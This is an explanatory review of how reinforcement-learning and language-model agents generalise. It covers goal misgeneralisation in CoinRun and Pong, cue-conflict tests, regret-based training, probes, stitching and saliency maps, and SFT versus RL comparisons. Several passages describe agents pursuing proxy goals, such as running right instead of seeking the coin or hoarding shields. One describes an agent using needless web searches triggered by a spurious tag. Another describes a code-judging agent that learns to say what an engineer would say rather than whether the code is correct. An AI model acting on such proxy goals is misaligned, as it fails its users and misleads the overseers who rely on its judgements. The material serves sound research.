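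The Pong agents are a weaker example of a misaligned goal than CoinRun, although Delfosse and colleagues describe them that way. An agent that plays at random level is not competently pursuing any goal, and it seems to have lost the cue it used to return the ball. An agent that lined up its paddle with the frozen one while the ball passed elsewhere would be evidence of a different goal. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) uses the hidden opponent to argue for agents that model cause and effect, since methods for automatically finding and correcting such shortcuts are still rare.

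### Designing a test around a cue

Removing a cue, as in Pong with the hidden opponent, shows whether the agent depends on it, but not where the agent would go if the cue were in the wrong place. The test also needs a control, like the Pong agent trained without the opponent.

A designer can separate a cue from the goal by varying the two independently. Langosco and colleagues did this by placing the coin at random. Some of these positions lie on the route the agent would take anyway, so those levels can't show whether it learned to seek the coin or to run right. The invisible-coin baseline accounts for such levels. A sharper measure would count only the levels in which an agent running right would miss the coin.

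A designer can also set two cues in conflict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Neither choice is correct, since training never established whether colour or shape mattered. One pair of objects can't show that the agent prefers colour in general, because the gem might be easier to see. Repeating the test with other colours and shapes would show whether it does. The experimenter should also count the trials in which the agent reaches neither object.

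For agents built on language models, the cue can be a piece of text. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train such agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In one training run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. They then gave the agent the same school mathematics problems with and without the tag. The agent searched the web on 0.9% of the problems without the tag and 40.1% of those with it. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so scoring only the final answers would have missed the shortcut.

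When Yang and colleagues attached tags that suggested programming to the mathematics problems in training, the tags had no comparable effect on the agent's use of code. They link this to competence, because the agent had improved at factual questions during training but not at mathematics. When they attached the programming tags to the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. Competence and the tag's meaning both seem to have contributed, though the evidence on competence comes from a single pair of tasks.

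### Did the agent make an error?

The CoinRun agent arguably made no mistake, since nothing in its training indicated that the coin mattered more than the right-hand end. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares (2023) objects to the term for a similar reason. It implies that the agent had the intended concept and extended it wrongly, when it may never have had that concept. Soares draws a comparison with evolution, in which primates that invent contraception have not misunderstood the goal of spreading their genes, because they were never pursuing it.

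In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes replied that the "mis" in "misgeneralisation" reflects the programmer's point of view. Programmers say that their software did the wrong thing even when the computer followed the code exactly. Langosco and colleagues likewise count the agent's choice of the yellow gem as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted it to collect lines.

If we accept the objection, the test still measures the learner's inductive bias. A designer who knows that a network and training method tend to produce agents that follow locations rather than objects can vary the locations in training. But the result then describes a way of training, so the test needs several agents trained with different random seeds, because a single agent might have learned its rule by chance. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across multiple seeds.

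The objection is also weaker when training did contain the relevant information. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Yet in training it had earned reward for apples and never for shields, so it had evidence about which mattered. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

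### Predicting which rule an agent will prefer

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured these preferences on a much larger scale. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of the agents on a second object. Each agent later faced 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The researchers gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs they had held back. The predictions were correct for about 90% of those pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even though training had not required them to have any.

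Shape usually influenced the agent's choice more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Both studies used mazes and PPO, so the difference may come from the particular objects or pictures. These conflicting results are a good reason not to generalise from one conflict test.

Brown and Young then built a simple model of how training creates a preference. Each feature, such as "red" or "cross", has its own strength, and training on an object raises the value of other objects that share its features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shape has strength 2 and colour has strength 1. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross

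2² / (2² + 1²) = 80%

of the red cross's value, and gives a red ring the remaining 20%. If the red cross ends up with a value of 5, the blue cross has 4 and the red ring has 1. The model turns values into choices with a logistic function, so an agent that goes to one of these two objects chooses the blue cross with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. The full model also allows the agent to confuse one feature with another.

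Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second object's new features, presumably because the shared feature already led them to it. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two, but a version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well. The study used only one network design and one random seed per agent.

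### Making the distinguishing levels count

A designer who knows which cues coincide can separate them in training, but often nobody knows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find levels that separate the cues automatically. It uses regret, the best possible return in a level minus the agent's actual return. An agent that always runs right has no regret when the coin is at the right and high regret when it misses a coin elsewhere. If the training method keeps choosing levels with high regret, the share of levels with a moved coin might rise from 2% to 50%, which would make the incentive to go to the coin 25 times as large. The researchers prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation.

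One study compared regret-based methods of choosing training levels with ordinary random sampling in three grid worlds. With random sampling, agents in two of the worlds pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. In the world where the cheese is usually in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods tested pursued the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing.

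In Keys and Chests, one of these methods did worse than random sampling because it estimated the best possible return badly, but it worked well when given the exact values. If no training level distinguishes between the rules, a method that only replays existing levels cannot find one that does. A method that edits levels can still succeed if its edits can create such a level.

Yang and colleagues changed the reward instead. They had another language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and deducted 0.5 for each unnecessary one. On the school mathematics problems, agents then searched only 0.2% of the time, with or without the tag. This is a little surprising, because the tag and the need to search still went together in training. The judge may have penalised searches on tagged questions that a competent model could answer unaided, which would have separated the two rules.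 Or the penalty may have made the agents search less in general.

All of these remedies need a correct reward in cases where the goals call for different behavior, and sometimes nobody can supply one. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the labels equally well. The rules differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the engineer would mislabel.

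## What do the tests reveal about an agent's internal representations?

If the robot gets through the door in 95 of 100 grey corridors and in none of 100 blue ones, at least three different faults could be the cause.

A robot that learned to open doors by pulling levers in grey corridors may fail in a blue one for several reasons. Its network's internal signals may no longer mark the lever as a lever against a blue wall, even though the lever is in view. Or the robot may recognise the lever as well as before but choose the wrong action, for example because blue also strengthens the signal for rolling forward. Or it may never have encoded the rule that pulling levers opens doors, and may instead have learned a separate response to each familiar picture of a grey corridor, with none for a blue one.

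A score can't tell these faults apart because it depends on the whole path from picture to action. Many agents' networks can be split into an encoder e, which turns the observation into a list of numbers (the representation), and a controller k, which turns those numbers into an action:

π(o) = k(e(o)).

Cherepanov and colleagues proved that repainting an environment lowers an agent's score only by changing its action probabilities. Those probabilities depend on both e and k, so either could be the source of the drop.

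Success is ambiguous too. The robot that heads for the green lamp passes every repainting test without representing what the lever does. Object-based agents may pass HackAtari's colour tests because their input hasn't changed. To find out what an agent represents, experimenters have to repair the input, swap parts of the network or read its internal signals.

### Translating the picture back

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an A3C agent on ordinary Breakout for 43 million frames, until it scored about 300 points. When they drew irrelevant shapes in the background, the agent scored almost nothing. They then repaired the input using image-to-image translation.

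Gamrian and Goldberg next trained a translator to turn each altered frame into the matching frame of the original game. The translator was a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They had no matched pairs of frames, so they trained the translator on two separate collections, one of altered frames and one of original frames, with the constraint that translating a frame and then translating it back should reproduce it. The agent then played the altered games using the translated frames, with its parameters unchanged.

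| Shapes added to Breakout | Score without translation | Score with translation |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| A square that occasionally moves | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 |

The original agent scored 302. Each figure comes from a test game, and the researchers used game scores to pick the best version of the translator, so small differences mean little. But a jump from 0 to 300 is too large for either to explain. The old policy was still intact, and only the unfamiliar picture had stopped it from working.

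The experiment doesn't show whether the shapes disrupted the encoder or the controller, because translation replaces them with familiar pictures before either one acts. It also doesn't show that the agent had learned a general rule, since an agent with a separate response to each familiar picture would also recover once those pictures came back.

Gamrian and Goldberg also tried training the old agent further on the altered games. With the fixed rectangle, new agents reliably passed 300 points, while agents that started from the old network struggled to pass 200 in the same number of frames. Yet the old agent could play well as soon as it got translated frames, so slow recovery is poor evidence that an agent learned nothing useful.

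Results were less clear in the driving game Road Fighter. An agent that scored over 10,000 on the first level scored 0 on the next three, which have the same rules but different scenery and roads. Translation raised its scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. The translator painted cars of other colours red, so the agent avoided some that were worth 1,000 points each. It also left some cars out, and the agent crashed into them. The last level also has sudden turns, which may demand skills that the agent never learned on the first level. The missing points could therefore come from translation errors or from a lack of skill.

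Gamrian and Goldberg call their method zero-shot because the policy doesn't train again. The method doesn't meet Kirk and colleagues' strict definition of the term, since the translator needed 100,000 frames from each new level.

### Joining parts of different agents

Two driving agents, one trained on a green background and the other on a red one, both need to represent bends in the road. Researchers can test whether their representations are compatible by joining one agent's encoder to the other's controller, a technique called stitching.

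Joining them directly rarely works, because training assigns meanings to the numbers arbitrarily. One network might use its fifth number for a left bend and another its ninth. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, therefore fitted a simple map from one representation to the other,

τ(x) = Rx + b,

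where R is a matrix and b a constant shift. They fitted it to pairs of frames that show the same situation in two colours, which they made by recolouring images or by replaying the same actions in both versions. The stitched policy is k₂(τ(e₁(o))), and neither agent trains any further.

| Encoder from an agent trained on | Controller from an agent trained on | Joined directly | Joined with the map |
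|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green, different random seed | 175 | 822 |
| Red | Green | 157 | 859 |
| Blue | Green | 137 | 839 |
| Green | Green, driving slowly | 148 | 764 |

In the green-to-green control, two agents trained on the same background did as badly when joined directly as agents trained on different ones, so a failed direct join is not evidence that colour changed the representation. With the map, all the combinations in the table drove well. The agents apparently represented road situations in much the same way, apart from a linear transformation.

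Stitching shows that a controller can work with a different encoder. Each encoder had trained on its own colour, so the result doesn't show that one encoder can handle both colours, or that the green agent could drive on red.

Stitching worked much less well in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. At normal gravity, stitched agents averaged between 8 and 52 points, against about 200 for whole agents and about −400 for parts joined directly. Yet the representations matched well in both games. Their average cosine similarity for paired frames, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, rose from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even a slight mismatch can send the lander off course, and a high average similarity can evidently hide such mismatches.

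An earlier method, *R3L* (2024), describes each observation by its similarity to a set of reference observations, which avoids the need to fit a map. But agents have to learn with these descriptions from the start, so the method can't be used to examine agents already trained without them.

Researchers can also replace the agent's encoder with a pretrained one. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), ordinary PPO agents had a success rate of 0.52 at the first level of changed appearance. PPO reached 0.72 with DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder that was kept frozen. But two other frozen encoders, I-JEPA and MAE, reached at most 0.47 and 0.35, so the benefit depends on what the encoder learned during pretraining. An agent that plans with a learned model reached 0.88 using DINOv2, although it also differed from the PPO agent in its learning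 algorithm and number of trained parameters.

### Reading the state from the network

A linear probe tests recognition more directly. The experimenter freezes the network and trains a linear classifier to predict a fact about the latent state from the network's internal signals. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains that fact in an easily readable form.

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* uses probes on agents that solve a puzzle of eight picture tiles and one gap by sliding the tiles until the picture is whole. The probe must predict the arrangement of the tiles, and only the number of training pictures varies. These results are for SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from stored experience.

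| Training pictures | Million steps to 80% success | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 97.6% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 93.3% |
| 20 | 4.52 | 80.7% |
| 30 | 9.23 | 66.7% |
| 50 | 10 (the limit) | 55.5% |

Across all the PPO and SAC agents, probe accuracy correlated at −0.81 with the number of steps needed to learn the puzzle, so agents with more readable representations tended to learn faster. Part of this correlation comes from the number of pictures, since adding pictures made the puzzle slower to learn and the state harder to read. Among agents trained with ten pictures, the link looks weaker. SAC with random changes to its training images had a probe accuracy of 89.7% and needed 0.82 million steps. SAC with CURL, which trains the encoder to match different versions of the same image, had a similar accuracy (89.5%) but needed 5.24 million.

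Fast learning also doesn't guarantee transfer. PPO, SAC and the model-learning agent DreamerV3 solved almost no puzzles made from unseen pictures, even after training on up to 100 pictures. The SAC agents trained on one picture failed as well, despite perfect probe accuracy.

This failure is hard to classify. To recognise the state of the puzzle, an agent has to know where each tile belongs. It can memorise this for a familiar picture, but for a new one it has to work it out from how the tiles fit together. Training never required that, so these agents may have lacked a general way of recognising the state even before the picture changed. They may still be just as good at sliding tiles into known positions.

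A probe can also respond to something other than what it is meant to detect. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a linear monitor on the internal signals of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, to warn of approaching failures when the images change. The monitor might only recognise the kind of image change used to train it, so the study also tests it on other kinds. Even a monitor that passes this test doesn't identify what causes the failure.

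### Does the agent use what it represents?

An agent may not use all the information that a probe can read from it when making decisions. Researchers can test whether it uses a piece of information by removing that information and watching what changes. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* with a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. They looked for combinations of internal signals that strongly affected the agent's estimate of success, and found some that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

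They then edited the network to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. If v is the direction in the representation that corresponds to buzzsaws, multiplying by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes everything along v and leaves the rest. For example, if v is (1, 0), the signals (3, 2) become (0, 2). After the edit, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the agent used the feature to avoid buzzsaws. The agent must have had other ways of detecting them too, since the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible.

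Hilton and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. They trained two networks for each number, and two researchers judged how consistently eight features in each network responded to the same relevant objects. The table averages their results.

| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
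| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

When trained on 100 levels, the network had features that concentrated on irrelevant background objects, and it seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level. When it was trained on many levels, most features corresponded to things a person would name. The proposed explanation, called the diversity hypothesis, is that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is diverse enough at that level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects.

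The interpretability judgements were rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Interpretability and performance on new levels also rise at different points. Agents trained on 3,000 levels already completed 90% of new ones, although the judges could interpret only about a third of their features, so an agent can evidently generalise well even when people can't interpret most of its features.

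An interpretable feature also doesn't show what the agent's goal is. Although this agent had a feature that responded to coins, it might still have run past a moved coin, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did.

### What can saliency maps establish?

Saliency maps are easier to produce than edits to the network, but easy to over-interpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on such maps. Only three of those claims had further experimental support.

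Saliency maps of Breakout agents highlight the tunnel through the bricks, but the highlighting seems to depend on the location rather than the tunnel itself. Atrey and colleagues reflected the bricks from left to right, and in another test the ball and paddle as well, but the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel. It should have done so if the agents had learned to aim at the tunnel, as is often claimed on the basis of these maps.

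In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers changed the score display in four ways, such as holding it constant or replacing it with random numbers. The agent did worse, to differing degrees, but the maps changed little. The maps correctly suggested that the score mattered, but, as with the Pong agents, they did not show how the agent used what they highlighted.

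Atrey and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how saliency maps are made. Many methods blur or mask pixels, which produces images the game could never show, and the network's response to those images may not be a good guide to how it behaves in normal play. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then changing the game to test them.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* follows that advice. The researchers added up the saliency within each object in a fixed set of Breakout frames and tracked each object's share throughout training. They compared ten agents for each of four algorithms. All the agents soon shifted attention from the bricks and on-screen score towards the ball and paddle, before their own scores noticeably improved.

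Later, DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to estimate the value of each action, put about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while PPO and A2C, which adjust the policy directly, put about 20% there. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their reward at points in training, while PPO and A2C lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

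QR-DQN reached about the same training score as PPO and A2C, roughly 400, so the score did not indicate this weakness. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy attention to bricks. But the robust and fragile agents used different families of algorithm, so some other difference between the families might have caused both the attention and the fragility. Comparing agents that use the same algorithm, or changing how much attention an agent pays to bricks, would be a stronger test. The method also needs a list of objects in advance and can miss relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle.

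### Reusing a learned model of the environment

Experimenters can more easily check whether an agent has learned a rule if the agent plans or practises with a learned world model, because they can test the model's predictions separately from the agent's choices.

Mesbah and Wu (2026) did this in *Before We Adapt*, using a small grid world of four rooms. They divide an environment's context into behavioural rules, such as what "forward" does, and physical circumstances, such as location and layout. The rules stay the same in their experiments, so the agent can always turn left, turn right, or move forward one cell if nothing blocks the way.

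They trained two kinds of agent in one room for 100,000 steps, with six random seeds each, then froze them and tested their predictions in the other rooms. Dyna-Q predicts the next observation. TD-MPC predicts the next state of its own learned representation. For each agent, Mesbah and Wu compared the prediction error E in a new situation with the average error in the training room:

G = log₁₀(E / average training error).

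A value of 1 means the error is ten times as large. They repeated the experiment with three kinds of observation. One gave the agent's coordinates and direction, another gave its direction and its distance from the nearest obstacle on each side, and the third combined the two.

When the agents observed coordinates, both agents' predictions got worse in new rooms, especially far outside the range of positions in training. Predictions stayed much more stable when the agents observed distances, and fell in between when they observed both. Moving an entire room 26 cells to the right leaves the distances the same, so part of the generalisation is already in the input, and the stability doesn't show that agents given distances had discovered a better rule. Mesbah and Wu therefore treat the distance results as an optimistic reference.

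The new rooms differ in both location and layout, so the researchers also changed each separately. Shifting the room by 26 or 39 cells without rearranging it still made the coordinate-based predictions worse. Rearranging the obstacles also caused errors, but some were unavoidable because coordinates don't show where the new obstacles are. Coordinates also don't show where the walls of a shifted room are, which affects predictions for the cells next to them. On open floor, though, an agent that had learned "forward adds one to the position" as a general rule should have predicted the move correctly. Errors there would suggest that the model learned the rule only for familiar coordinates.

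Mesbah and Wu trained linear probes on TD-MPC's representations to read the agent's direction and its position within the training room, then used the same probes in new rooms. The probes sometimes failed there, most severely when the agent had trained on coordinates and the room had shifted. The representations of matching states could also become less similar from one room to another.

The study measures prediction errors rather than rewards, so it doesn't show how much these failures would hurt an agent's behaviour. When a probe fails, the representation may have lost the agent's position, or it may still encode it in a form that the old probe can't read. Training a fresh probe in the new room would help distinguish these two cases.

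## Do language-model agents keep a learned rule when names, instructions or scenes change?

When someone swapped command numbers 3 and 4, the robot in the corridor could discover the change only by trying one of them. With an agent built on a language model, the experimenter can write the change into the instructions. A language model is a network trained on a very large collection of text to predict text. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it write its actions as words and read what happens next. Because the instructions are part of what the agent observes, a single policy can be optimal under both the old names and the new ones, as Irpan and Song require of a fair test.

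An agent that fails to follow the new text after such a change may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill but be applying it as if the old names, instructions or scene were still in place. Unlike the Atari agents, language models have been trained on text about levers, doors and card games, so some of what looks like transfer may be knowledge they had before the experiment.

### A card game with revalued cards

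Developers usually adapt a language model either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers, or by reinforcement learning (RL), which lets it produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two using a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that can also read images.

One of their tasks is a card game. The model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, the prompt stated that the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, it stated that they count as 11, 12 and 13. Suppose the hand is a jack, a king and two 2s. Under the training rule, 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24 is correct. Under the test rule, the same sum is 28, so the model has to find a different formula, such as 11 + 13 + 2 − 2.

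The other task is to follow written directions through city streets, turning at landmarks such as a named restaurant. During training, the model chose among eight compass directions. In the test, it chose among "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right".

Chu and colleagues call both of these rule variations, but they are different kinds of change. Revaluing the jack alters a rule, because it changes which formulas earn reward, though the prompt states the new rule. The new direction words leave the streets as they were and mostly relabel the actions. They don't map exactly onto the old words, because "north" is always the same direction while "left" depends on which way the agent is facing.

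In separate experiments, the researchers kept the rules and changed the scene. They trained models on cards from the black suits and tested them on red ones, which changes only the rendering. They also trained models on routes in New York and tested them in cities around the world, which changes the layout as well as the scenery.

All the models began with the same SFT. The researchers then trained one with reinforcement learning and another with more SFT, using equal computation for each. The figures are test scores in per cent.

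| Change in the test | Task | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards revalued | Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Face cards revalued | Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New direction words | Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New direction words | Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red suits | Cards, as images | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
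| Other cities | Navigation, with images | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved all six scores, and further SFT lowered all six. With the new direction words, the text model got 80.8% of its steps right before any reinforcement learning, so it already had most of the ability to cope with them. Reinforcement learning increased that ability, and further SFT almost eliminated it.

Those navigation scores count single steps, which makes the improvement look smaller than it would over whole routes. If a route takes ten steps and errors are independent, a model that gets 80.8% of steps right completes about 12% of routes, and one that gets 91.8% right completes about 42%. The card scores already count whole hands. Even after reinforcement learning, the model failed on about 85% of hands with revalued face cards, a modest result for a method expected to generalise.

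The comparison is complicated because reinforcement learning worked only after some SFT. Without SFT to teach the format, the model gave long, rambling answers that the scoring program could not use. Reinforcement learning also failed after too much SFT, because it could not correct a model that had already settled on the training rule.

The model also had several attempts at each hand, with feedback from a checking program after each one. Reinforcement learning raised its score with revalued cards by 5.99 percentage points when it had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. The benefit therefore depended heavily on the chance to correct mistakes, and some of it may have come from learning within an episode rather than from a rule carried over from training.

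With image input, reinforcement learning also made the model better at reading the cards, while SFT made it worse. A higher score with revalued cards may therefore partly reflect better card reading. SFT also never matched reinforcement learning on the original version of the image game, even after ten more runs with different settings, so the two image models had not learned the game equally well before the cards were revalued.

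### Right moves under the wrong names

Models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) might fail on new instructions because they have forgotten how to solve the task or because they ignore the instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to distinguish between these two causes.

Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The Sokoban training data contained 3,981 positions from small puzzles with one box, each paired with a correct move. In training, the prompt always used the names Up, Down, Left and Right for the moves. The test prompts replaced these with the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or an arbitrary set in which an asterisk meant up and M meant right. The puzzle stayed the same, and the prompt listed what each new name meant.

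The SFT models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B solved 98% and 92% of puzzles, respectively, under the old names, but none under any of the three sets of new names.

The researchers then built "fake environments", in which the prompt asked for the new names but the program accepted only the old ones, so a model that followed its instructions would score zero. The SFT models scored 93% and 90%. They could evidently still solve the puzzle, but were writing "Up" where the prompt asked for "1". An ordinary test, which accepts only the new names, would have recorded this as a complete failure to transfer.

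Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models used permitted names during training. The models usually did at first, but the share then fell rapidly, so they could follow this kind of instruction before SFT and lost the habit during it. This makes sense because the naming line in the prompt never changed. The rules "use the names in the prompt" and "write Up, Down, Left or Right" fit every training example equally well, just as "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" did in CoinRun.

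The remedy was to vary the names of the moves during training, much as a game-playing agent is trained on many levels. For each training example, the researchers picked four random words to stand for the moves and stated in the prompt which word meant which move. Success under the new names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and success in the fake environment fell to zero.

The results for the card game are more complicated. These are the success rates of the Qwen model, in per cent.

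| Training | Sokoban, old names | Sokoban, new names | Sokoban, fake | Face cards worth 10, as in training | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 93 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| The same, with varied prompts | 91 | 84–92 | 0 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT on written reasoning | 100 | 22–80 | 3 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| The same, with varied prompts | 100 | 97–100 | 0 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
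| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55–76 | 0 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts helped a great deal when the face cards were worth 5 but hardly at all when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, as in the test Chu and colleagues used. The training examples contained no numbers above 10, so Chu and colleagues' models could have failed because the arithmetic was unfamiliar or because they didn't attend to the prompt. Making the face cards worth 5 comes much closer to testing only whether a model follows the instruction.

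Models trained on examples with written reasoning could handle the larger numbers. When the prompts were also varied, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beat reinforcement learning on everything in the table.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, however, because the best SFT models depended on it. They imitated written reasoning from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The models trained with reinforcement learning for comparison were also weak in places. The Llama model, for example, solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even under the old names. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the version of the model with the best average over these tests, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. They studied only two tasks and two base models.

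Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance in such comparisons. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used eight attempted solutions per question, while ordinary SFT used one. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning task, so the results are not evidence about agents in environments. When SFT learned from as many attempts as reinforcement learning, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it transferred about equally well. With a suitable mixture of sources it transferred better, but 90% of it came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

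These replies suggest that the variety of the training data matters more than the choice of method. Reinforcement learning produces some of that variety because the model keeps generating new attempts, while with SFT someone has to build it into the data.

### When the whole environment changes

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests far larger changes than renaming the moves in Sokoban, which alters one line of a prompt. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one text environment, then tested them in four others. The five environments are ALFWorld (household chores), BabyAI (a grid world), WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (making items from recipes).

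These environments differ in their goals, rules, required knowledge and command format. An agent that does badly in a new one hasn't necessarily lost a rule it learned, because that rule may not apply there. The experiment measures whether more general habits, such as planning ahead or reading feedback carefully, carry over.

A 3B model trained on ALFWorld improved on harder tasks there, but little of its new skill carried over to other environments. Training raised its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 91.8, a gain of 78.6 points, while its scores in four other environments rose by an average of 4.9 points. Training on easy ALFWorld tasks alone raised its score on the hard ones from 8.0 to 82.0, so it had not just memorised particular chores.

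Like Rusu and colleagues' specialists, the models trained directly in each environment show how much improvement was possible. On WebShop, the 3B model scored 15.3 before training, 21.9 after training on ALFWorld and 87.9 after training on WebShop. Training on ALFWorld therefore produced about 9% of the gain from training on WebShop.

Transfer was much better between some pairs of environments. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the agent learned to search for the key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

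Xi and colleagues attribute that drop to BabyAI's interface, which lists the available actions at every step. They found that the agent came to depend on this list, which served as a shortcut like the lamp above the lever. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 3B model had the same BabyAI training and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Training another 7B agent on BabyAI with the list hidden would test the explanation directly.

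Interfaces can also hide what an agent knows. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command. An agent that understands the chore but words its command wrongly gets no hint about what to fix, and its score will look the same as that of an agent that doesn't know what to do.

Training in several environments worked better than training in one and relying on transfer. A 7B agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for an agent trained only on TextCraft. The first agent's WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3.

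### Learning a hidden rule by playing

Language-model agents can also learn without changing their parameters, by keeping a record of earlier attempts and reading it before the next one. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning in *Learn2Play Bench*, using 20 text games they invented. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, but not the rules. In one game, working hard does nothing for the player's career, while stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. The agent plays several episodes, gets a score after each, and must work out the rules from what happens.

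In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change from one episode to the next while the core rule stays the same. For each of these reshuffled games, the researchers made a control version that repeats the same instance every time. They then compared how fast agents improved in the two versions over ten episodes, by fitting a straight line to the scores:

score in episode t ≈ β₀ + β₁t.

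The learning slope, β₁, is the number of points gained per episode on a normalised scale. A slope of 4.90 is a rise of about 44 points from the first episode to the tenth, and a slope of 2.23 is a rise of about 20.

| Model | Slope, same instance repeated | Slope, instances reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
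| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

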